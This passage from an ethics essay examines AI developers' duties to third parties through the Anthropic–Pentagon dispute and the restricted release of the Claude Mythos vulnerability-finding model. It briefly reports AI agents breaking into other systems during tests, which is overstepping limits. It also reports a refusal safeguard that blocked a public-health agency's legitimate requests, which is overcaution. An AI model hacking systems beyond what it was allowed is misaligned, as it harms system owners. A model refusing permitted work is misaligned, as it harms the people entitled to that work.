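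*The Agents of Justice*, by Hickey, Meijers and colleagues (2021), distinguishes being responsible for justice from being committed to it. A government may be responsible for cutting emissions and refuse to do so, while the activist Greta Thunberg is committed to the cause without being responsible for the result. A defender of the state-centred account could say that a developer that repairs waterworks for free is like Thunberg, doing something admirable that nobody could demand. But Hickey and colleagues allow that a voluntary commitment can become a responsibility once people legitimately come to expect it. If the developer warns towns about flaws for five years and the towns stop paying for their own checks, it can't stop warning them without notice.

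### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations has tried to divide the work between states and companies in more detail. UN draft norms from 2003 would have required companies to promote, respect and protect human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". Businesses and states objected, and the norms never became binding. The political scientist John Ruggie then led work on the more modest UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011.

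*Preventing corporate involvement in mass atrocity crimes* (Davis, 2016) summarises the three parts of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by others, including businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means taking care not to infringe them and dealing with any harm the companies are involved in. Victims should have better access to a remedy, which both states and companies have to help provide. The principles created no new legal obligations for states. The companies' responsibility expresses what society expects of them, though some of it overlaps with national law.

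"Respect" sounds like a duty merely to do no harm, but Davis's account of it goes further than that. What a company should do depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through its products and business partners. We could apply her categories to the waterworks as follows:

| Developer's involvement | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its own agent disables the pumps during a test | Prevent or reduce the harm, and remedy it |
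| Contributes to the harm | It keeps serving a customer whom it has reason to think is planning an attack | Prevent or reduce the harm, help to remedy it, and use its influence over the customer |
| Is only linked to the harm | A customer gets around good safeguards | Use its influence over the customer |
| Has no involvement | It could repair an old flaw | Nothing beyond what it volunteers |

The first three rows cover much of what a duty to protect would require. A developer that cuts off a customer to stop an attack is protecting the town from somebody else, even though this would count as respect under the Guiding Principles. The division between states and companies makes a real difference in the last row, where it excludes a company whose only connection with the towns is that it can help them.

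The UN's doctrine for the worst crimes is even more explicitly state-centred. Under the "responsibility to protect", which member states accepted in 2005, each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help it do so. The Security Council may authorise coercion only when peaceful means have clearly failed.

Some scholars, including Forrer and Seyle (2016) in *Corporate Responsibility to Protect Populations from Mass Atrocities*, have asked whether business shares the responsibility to protect. Davis takes a limited step in that direction by using the Guiding Principles to work out how companies can avoid involvement in atrocities, but she leaves the responsibility to protect with states.

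One of her examples is Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile phone operator. Political parties used its network to spread hate speech around the disputed 2007 election, and violence followed. Before the 2013 election, the company adopted a code of conduct to keep such messages out of its bulk texting service.

A developer whose model was writing the messages would have a similar responsibility to stop it. Suppose instead that its model could find early signs of a massacre in satellite photographs, and that the killers had never used any of its products. Under Davis's framework, the company would have no duty to look for those signs, though doing so would be a welcome contribution to peace.

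### Companies that rule the people around them

Valentini thinks that the political view can give some companies primary duties too. Her argument concerns multinational companies in places where the state hardly functions. A worker there might spend sixteen hours a day in a foreign company's factory that no labour inspector ever visits. The company makes and can enforce the rules that govern most of her waking life, so it has a kind of authority over her. Because the local state cannot interfere, the company also has a kind of sovereignty. If a state can legitimately hold such privileges only when it secures people's basic rights, the same should be true of a company.

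Valentini argues that people who choose their state still have human rights against it, in reply to the objection that the worker signed a contract, whereas few people choose their state. For example, an Italian who moves to Canada because he loves its landscape and becomes a citizen still has human rights against Canada. And a worker whose only alternative is hunger has not freely chosen the factory.

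She limits these duties to what the company controls, such as working conditions, pollution and the conduct of its guards. The company doesn't have to provide schools and housing for the whole district, or spend so much on protecting people that it goes out of business. Collins would deny that the company itself can complain about being driven out of business, but she could accept Valentini's further point that local people may depend on the jobs. A company that finds even these duties too demanding can decide not to operate there.

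The argument would apply to some people whom AI developers affect. If a developer employed people to label data in a country with no working labour law, it might have primary duties to them. Valentini also leaves open whether a company has some authority over neighbours whom it forbids to obstruct its operations, who could include people living beside a guarded data centre. The case for duties to ordinary users is weaker. A developer sets rules for them and can ban them, but most can switch to a rival, and they live under its rules far less than the factory worker does.

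It does much less for strangers. The people who drink the towns' water do not obey the developer, and the developer makes no rules for them. It can affect their safety, but this is not the same as ruling them. We could stretch "authority" to cover any power over someone's safety, but then every driver would have authority over nearby pedestrians, and Gates would have it over any village he could save. Valentini's distinction between Gates and the government would disappear. (Florian Wettstein and Karp, on whom she draws, place more weight on the public functions that a company takes on.)

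So if a developer owes these strangers protection, it must be for a reason other than authority, such as having created the danger or being able to rescue them easily. Cases where the state fails show how well the state-centred account works without such reasons.

### A state too weak to protect

Suppose the towns are in a poor country whose government has no security agency and cannot afford the repairs. By the principle that "ought implies can", the government has no duty to make the repairs this month. Valentini says such a state has only a long-term duty to become capable, while the international community has a secondary duty to help. If nobody helps and criminals poison the water, the townspeople's human rights are unfulfilled, but on her account the state has not violated them.

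That may be right about the state, but it leaves the towns with no one in particular to turn to. Since "the international community" is not an agent, some foreign government, UN body, charity or company has to act, and Valentini doesn't say which. Williams notes the same weakness in any account based only on roles, which would have us send in the firefighter but gives no guidance if he never arrives.

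His solution is to rank the remaining candidates by what they can do and whether they helped cause the problem. If one of the people outside the burning building started the fire, we may want to rank that person first. But if she uses a wheelchair, she probably cannot carry anyone out, and we have to consider who else can. For the waterworks, this suggests turning first to the firm that sold the faulty software, provided it still has engineers, and then to the developer. The developer could warn the towns in the meantime, since a warning would not interfere with what anyone else does.

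Valentini worries that if companies take over the state's work too readily, the state may find it harder to develop its own abilities. A government that can rely on a foreign developer to repair its waterworks every year has little reason to train engineers. This is a good reason to train local staff during the repair or hand the work over by an agreed date, but not to withhold help when an attack is a week away.

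### A state without the technical ability

A state may have the money and authority to protect people but lack the skills. In an earlier version of our example, the security agency needed months for a repair that the developer could make in a week. It doesn't follow that the duty passes to the developer, because the state can pay the developer to repair the software or, if the law allows, order it to, just as a government that owns no helicopters can hire one for a mountain rescue.

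The European Union shows that public authorities can direct the companies that build advanced models without being able to build one themselves. The EU is not a state, but its members have given it some of a state's powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine would therefore be 15 per cent of turnover.

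The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents broke into other systems during tests. The law may not cover those tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who think the tests fall under an exemption for research.

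A regulator also cannot act on what it doesn't know. If a developer discovers that its model can break into waterworks, no official can order it to warn the towns until somebody tells the official. Even a state-centred account must therefore include a duty for companies to inform the state. A reporting law could make this a legal duty, but no legislature can list in advance every ability that a new model might have, so the duty has to be a moral one where the law has gaps.

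Valentini also thinks companies, like everyone else, should do what they reasonably can to help create institutions that can secure human rights. A developer is in a weak position to tell the towns to rely on the government while lobbying against any rule that would let the government protect them.

These powers also stop at borders. The EU can keep a dangerous model off its own market, and a developer may then change the model everywhere because maintaining one version is cheaper. But a town in Peru would benefit only by luck. O'Neill's difficulty arises again here, even though the EU is neither weak nor unjust.

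### A state whose demands might harm strangers

A capable state may also ask a company for something the company believes would endanger people. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made such a request of Anthropic in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that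 Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

On 24 February, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws.

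The government's main argument was that decisions about military operations belong to the president and the American people. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over those operations and said that this power did not belong to "unelected tech executives". His argument applies the state-centred account to defence, where voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no such power over the head of a company.

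The department also argued that it could not rely on Claude. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had asked for a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. If so, officers would understandably object, since there may be no time for a phone call during an attack. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

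Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate case for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he is concerned about the uncertainty that arises when the armed forces depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She noted it was undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the department has installed it. She also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and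 on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. It had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, CNA reports in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

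| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do Anthropic's good intentions matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

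Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

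These rulings concern procurement, speech and fair procedure. They do not address whether Anthropic had any duties to the people it said it was worried about. Those people are mostly third parties, such as Americans an agency might watch or civilians an autonomous weapon might mistake for soldiers.

The state-centred account supports the government less in this case than it first seems to. As O'Neill describes the usual picture, secondary agents must conform to the *just* requirements of states, so they have no duty to meet an unjust demand. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also respect human rights when national rules conflict with those rights, for example by asking the government to clarify a rule or by challenging it. A government's order does not always excuse its supplier. Davis mentions criminal complaints in France against the companies Amesys and Qosmos over surveillance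 equipment that allegedly enabled torture in Gaddafi's Libya and Assad's Syria. The United States differs from those regimes, but a supplier in any country has to consider what its customer will do with the product.

However, somebody has to judge whether a demand is just, and the best judge is different for each of the two restrictions. Whether Claude can reliably tell a civilian from a soldier is largely a technical question, and Anthropic has tested the model more than anyone else. How far a government may watch its citizens is a political question. Anthropic has no special expertise in it, and an elected legislature has a much better claim to decide it. Anthropic's point that the law has not caught up is a good reason to ask Congress for a new law, but it does not give the company the authority to decide what the law should be.

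Refusing to take part is different from making a law. If Anthropic declines to supply Claude for surveillance, the government can buy another model or build one. Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeal hearing that the government can decline to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Lin also said that the department is free to choose its supplier. A company would be taking over the state's role if it secretly trained a model to fail in operations it disliked, or kept a way to switch the model off. An openly stated limit leaves the decision with the government, although it may make the decision more expensive.

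The appeals court's worry about training has some basis, because a restriction built into a model can block uses that nobody meant to block. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic acted maliciously, but a safeguard meant to protect third parties had hindered an agency that also protects them. This is a reason to tell government customers exactly what a model will refuse and to let them test it before relying on it, as the department already does.

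Anthropic's refusal may have protected very few people. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The refusal is therefore easier to defend as a way of not contributing to a harm than of preventing one. A person has a good reason to refuse to drive a getaway car even if the robbers can easily find another driver.

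## Private companies with public power: restricted access to Claude Mythos

About six weeks after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos to protect themselves. The model could find hidden flaws in most important software. Deciding who could use it looks more like governing than declining to take part in something does, and a company with this kind of power may also have some of a government's duties.

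### When power brings public duties

In *The Duty to Protect* (2010), Florian Wettstein argues that some multinational companies already have such duties. He called the multinational company a "quasi-governmental institution" in the subtitle of his 2009 book. His argument starts from complicity, or knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong. A company is directly complicit if it helps with a particular abuse, as when Enron provided helicopters that Indian police used against protesters in 1997. It is silently complicit if it says nothing about abuses it has the power to influence.

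In 1995, the Nigerian government executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight fellow activists after they protested against the damage oil companies were doing. Shell told its critics that a commercial company should not interfere in a sovereign state's legal processes. A frightened villager who fails to protest has not approved of anything, but Shell was so powerful in Nigeria that an objection might have made the government think again, so Wettstein counts its silence as support. He concludes that companies with this much political authority have a duty to protect people, mainly by speaking out.

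He does not want companies to become private governments, so he sets three conditions. A company should work with other organisations, act in the open, and respond to public concern rather than act purely on its own convictions.

The weakest step in this argument is from influence to authority. Wettstein defines authority as governing power that people perceive as legitimate, and he includes power that nobody challenges. Shell had influence over the Nigerian government, but Saro-Wiwa's movement challenged the company, so its authority over the protesters is doubtful by Wettstein's own definition.

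David Karp's test handles this case better. Karp holds that an organisation has a specific responsibility for human rights if it is public in the relevant sense, and that companies can be more public, and states less public, than they seem. His *Responsibility for Human Rights, Non-State Actors and Political Responsiveness* connects being public to how an organisation deals with a particular public. If it feels compelled to respond politically to those people, it has gained authority in practice (de facto authority), whether or not it is entitled to it. His example is the mining company Vale, which runs social projects in the Carajás region of the Brazilian Amazon and faces protests from indigenous and other local people. On this view, the protests indicate Vale's authority, because people make political demands of whoever seems to be in charge.

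One difficulty is that a callous company might escape the duty, because a company that ignores every protest does not feel compelled to respond to anybody. Karp could reply that we should consider both the demands people make of the company and its answers to them.

Friedland, who bases a company's duty to assist on how well placed it is to help, objects that a people never gives authority to a profit-seeking company. Nobody elected the directors of Shell or Vale, for example. This seems right, but Karp already concedes that de facto authority is "neither legitimate nor permanent". Friedland's objection therefore limits what a company may decide for other people more than what it owes them. Similarly, someone who grabs the wheel of a bus without any right to drive it must still keep the passengers safe.

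### Withholding Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

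Criminals could use the same ability to attack, so Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected defenders. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits to use the model. It also donated $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

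On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included companies in power, water and healthcare, sectors with few companies in the first group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

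Ten days later the US government restricted access to two newer Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was for selected defenders, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with safeguards that block most hacking work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, so the company shut both down for everyone. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access to the older preview model, while ENISA lost it. About two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026)).

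### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it, so we need to know how many flaws the project has fixed as well as how many it has found.

Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical in severity. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and developers have released more than 9,300 patches (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*). If each patch fixes one flaw, that is about 7 per cent of the total. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful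 AI models to more security teams*). Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because companies such as Microsoft often repair their own software without announcing the flaws.

Anthropic publishes more about its open-source work, and critics have used those figures against it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that of 37,966 findings, Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these numbers and agrees with them, but disagrees with how VulnCheck reads them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws as patched, because it includes cases where the people who maintain the software released a fix without answering the report. It had also told maintainers about only 5,087 flaws, in 680 projects, so nobody could have expected them to fix all 37,966. The share of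 flaws fixed depends heavily on which figures we use:

| Flaws fixed | Out of | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629 patched | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded, but even there, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch at the start of November.

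The two sides also disagree about how many of the findings are real. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent are, but this figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total, and it counts duplicates as real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck connects these reports with a newer scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers, which may partly explain the difference. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for everything at once.

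VulnCheck doubts the danger itself, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the usual share at 5 or 6 per cent, so 0.5 per cent is strikingly low. This might mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers. It might also mean that defenders fixed them in time, which is what the project is for, and the number alone cannot tell us which. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and KIberblick runs a small scanning project of its own, so neither is entirely disinterested.)

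In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It launched a programme for power grids, water systems and transport networks, which includes sending engineers to work on site. It also began offering free scans to open-source projects.

The main obstacle is the amount of work that each report creates. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Suppose a volunteer can fix two flaws a month and receives 30 valid reports. If attackers get a similar model in six months, she will have fixed 12 flaws by then and left 18 open. She can still prevent most of the harm if she starts with the worst flaws, but Claude's severity ratings may not help her identify them. According to a VulnCheck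 analysis cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly.

Beyond a certain point, then, helping her with repairs does more good than sending her more reports. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund partly for this purpose. The fund pays in Claude credits, which can be used to draft a patch but not to pay a volunteer for time off work to test it.

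### How access works now

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, which it set out in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its generally available models still block most hacking work. Security professionals can apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks, all of which include Mythos:

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers |
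| Red Team | Also simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

The level of access makes a large difference. Help Net Security describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten hacking challenges. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed four attempts with Defense access and 34 with Red Team access.

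Other organisations can get some of the benefit without using Mythos directly. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to have Mythos scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified security teams in the American public sector can now use the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's cloud service for government work.

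### Whom Anthropic protected first

Each new user made a leak more likely, so in April Anthropic could not safely give Mythos to everyone who needed protection and had to choose whom to serve first. Just Security mentions that at least one group did gain unauthorised access, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

There is a good argument for giving large software makers access first. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update becomes safer without using Mythos itself, so giving access to one company can protect millions of people. However, this does not help organisations that use old software that is no longer patched. Just Security names schools, hospitals and utilities among those that may miss out, because they cannot afford good defences or newer systems. The towns in our example, with their twenty-year-old control software, would be in the same position.

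Anthropic's estimate that an attack on most of the new partners could affect 100 million people is a reasonable first guide to importance, but it doesn't measure how much access would help those people. Suppose a software maker has 100 million users and a 1 per cent chance of suffering a major attack this year. It has an excellent security team, so Mythos would reduce that chance only to 0.99 per cent, sparing 10,000 people on average. A water company serves only 200,000 people, but it has a 20 per cent chance of an attack, which Mythos would halve. This would spare 20,000 people on average, and poisoned water is usually worse than a stolen password. If only one can have access, the water company should get it.

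Counting people in this way also favours large countries. If a nation of ten million lost its entire power grid, the number of people affected would still be far below 100 million. Anthropic did not present the figure as a minimum, and water and power companies were among the June partners. But an organisation wanting to apply could not tell how much its size would count against it.

At first, most of those with access were American. Just Security reported in the spring that foreign governments had very little access to Mythos, and that European allies were asking why a private American company was making decisions that mattered so much to their security. Companies in China and Russia had no early access. Anthropic has a strong reason not to give a powerful hacking model to organisations that might pass it to a hostile intelligence service. But patients in a Chinese hospital are third parties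 too, and if Singer is right that distance makes no moral difference, they have as strong a claim to protection as patients in Ohio. Anthropic can meet part of that claim without giving anyone in China the model, by reporting flaws in open-source software. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw, hospitals everywhere can install the update.

Commercial interests could also have affected the choice of partners. The launch partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. But they also maintain some of the most important software in the world, so an impartial committee would probably have chosen them too. Commercial ties are more worrying in borderline cases, where a paying customer and a poorer organisation have similar claims to access.

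### Whether Anthropic deserves credit for the rescue

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the premise of the project as "deeply uncomfortable" (the writer's fiancé works at Anthropic). That premise seems to imply that the only way to protect people from dangerous models is to build them first. On this description, Anthropic resembles the runner who knocked a child into the pond, and nobody would praise that runner for pulling the child out.

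But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic did not create the flaws. Suppose a locksmith makes a key that opens half the locks in town. She did not make the faulty locks, and if thieves will soon have a similar key anyway, people are better off with her warning. Still, because she made a dangerous key, she has a duty to guard it and to help the owners replace their locks.

How much good she does depends on what would have happened without her. Suppose thieves would have made their own key in twelve months, but news of her key spurs them to make one in nine. The owners lose three months of safety but gain nine months of warning. That helps owners who can replace their locks within nine months, but harms those who cannot afford a new lock.

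Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that models anyone can download would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. If they are right, holding back would only have delayed the danger. But Anthropic, which made one of these forecasts, benefits if people believe them, and building a model can help rivals catch up. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have matched American models partly by training on their outputs. Platformer adds that the existence of Mythos gives thieves a much better reason to break into Anthropic.

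The credits are also less generous than $100 million in cash would be. Anthropic sets the price of its own model, so the credits may cost it much less than their face value, and it planned to charge participants once the credits ran out. But a company can profit from carrying out a duty, as Roche would if it sold its cancer drug at a reduced price, so these commercial benefits don't show that the project was only marketing. If Anthropic owed defenders a head start because it had made the danger worse, its motives do not affect whether they received one.

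Anthropic's position also differs from that of the company in Dunfee's account, which has no other involvement in the problem and must help because of its "unique competency." In April Anthropic was unusually competent to find these flaws, but only because it had built the model that made them easier to exploit.

### Whether a company may decide

A duty to help would not by itself give Anthropic the right to choose whom to help. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), restricted access has made AI companies "a new power center", because they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. OpenAI has a similar programme. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed that a private company now had powerful ways into "almost every software project you've heard of".

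The legitimacy objection is that no private actor has the right to decide who can defend critical infrastructure. When a government chooses which power stations to protect, people who disagree can complain to their representatives, vote against it, and sometimes go to court, but people who live near a power station that Anthropic passed over have none of these options. They may not even know that Anthropic passed it over, since the company has not published the full list of who has access.

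The objection applies even if Anthropic chooses well. Suppose two rival governments claim to rule the same country, and each asks for Mythos to protect the national grid. Anthropic might pick the better one, but it would be taking sides in a civil conflict without a mandate from anyone who lives there. Refusing both would also affect the outcome if one of them already had better defences.

Defenders of the project can reply that it was urgent. If attackers were going to have similar tools within about six months, a long public consultation would have used up most of the time available for repairs. In an emergency we often accept decisions from people without formal authority. When a theatre catches fire, somebody near the door may direct the crowd until the firefighters arrive. But urgency justifies this only for a short time, and only if the person taking charge is trying to protect everyone.

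It is also unclear which public body could have taken over in April. The US government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two were in court. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the launch and offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but Platformer could not establish whether the government was accepting it. Just Security reported soon afterwards that the administration was resisting a plan to give 70 more organisations access.

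The government did not do much better when it took control in June. Anthropic said the order included no details of the security concern behind it, and ENISA lost access while some American companies kept theirs. Europeans have given American officials no more authority over them than they have given Anthropic. This is O'Neill's point that states are badly placed to secure justice abroad. Public control therefore answers the objection only for the people whom the controlling body represents.

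Anthropic responded that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is a sensible standard, and it applies to Anthropic too. Its choice in April of which organisations could use Mythos was probably well grounded in technical facts, but it was not very transparent, and organisations that did not get access could not tell whether it was fair.

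Defenders of the restricted release can also point out that every alternative would have been a private decision too. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have given attackers the model before most of their targets could prepare, and keeping it internal and saying nothing would have left open flaws that Anthropic knew about. This is close to Wettstein's point that a powerful company's silence is not neutral, although he was thinking of abuses by governments, and hackers do not depend on Anthropic's approval.

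This is the most persuasive of the replies, but it assumes that Anthropic already has the model. It does not justify the earlier decision to build one without first agreeing with anybody how to share the protection. Some ways of choosing who gets access are also better than others. By Wettstein's three conditions for corporate speech, the project did well on collaboration, since it involved competitors, charities and some public bodies. It was fairly responsive to criticism, because the June expansion added sectors that the first round had missed, but it did much worse on openness.

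### Making the decision more legitimate

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest improvement, and Anthropic has partly done this. The October scheme describes who can apply for each level, and the company expects to answer most applications for Defense access within a few days. But existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized level without new approval for the models they already use. An organisation that Anthropic chose in April, by criteria it had described only loosely, can therefore keep the most powerful access, while a newcomer must pass a formal review. Anthropic could also explain how it ranks applicants when it cannot take them all, including whether it prioritises those with the fewest defences of their own.

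The US government already provides outside review at the Specialized level by helping to vet each member. This makes it less likely that the company will favour its customers, but it gives a foreign electric utility little reassurance. A panel with members from several countries would be more convincing. It could examine a sample of decisions every month, including rejections, and publish its findings. It would not have to approve each application in advance, which would slow the process down. Some details would have to stay secret, because a public list of organisations without access would show attackers which targets are easier.

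A right of appeal would help applicants whose circumstances the criteria don't cover. A small utility might be rejected because it serves few people, even though it supplies the region's only hospital. Someone other than the staff who rejected it should hear its appeal quickly. If defenders have a six-month lead, a 90-day appeal would use up about half of it, so a decision within a week or two would be more useful than a very thorough one. An applicant that loses its appeal could still have Mythos scan its code and receive the results, which is much less risky than letting it use the model directly.

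The most complete answer would be to let a public body decide who gets access. Anthropic suggested in April that "an independent, third-party body" including public and private organisations might eventually be the ideal home for such work. It has since expanded its own programme. A public body would need technical staff, secure computers and some standing in more than one country, and would take time to set up. It could start by choosing who gets access while Anthropic continues to run the model and watch for misuse.

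Such a body could hardly have been ready by April 2026, but that excuse will be weaker next time. Anthropic wrote in June that it expects to face the same kind of problem again as models gain other abilities that help both attackers and defenders.

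## Duties of the AI industry as a whole

Anthropic could hold Mythos back on its own, but that would protect people only until a rival built a similar model. Suppose the towns need a year to repair their control software. One developer already has a model that can break into it, and two rivals will have such models in four and six months. If only the first developer holds its model back, the towns get four months. They get the full year only if all three developers hold back.

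It is hard to attribute a duty to slow down to the AI industry as a whole, because the industry is an unstructured group, meaning a set of agents with no shared decision procedure. It has no board that could commit OpenAI, Google and Meta to anything, so it lacks the feature that makes a single company a plausible holder of duties.

### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

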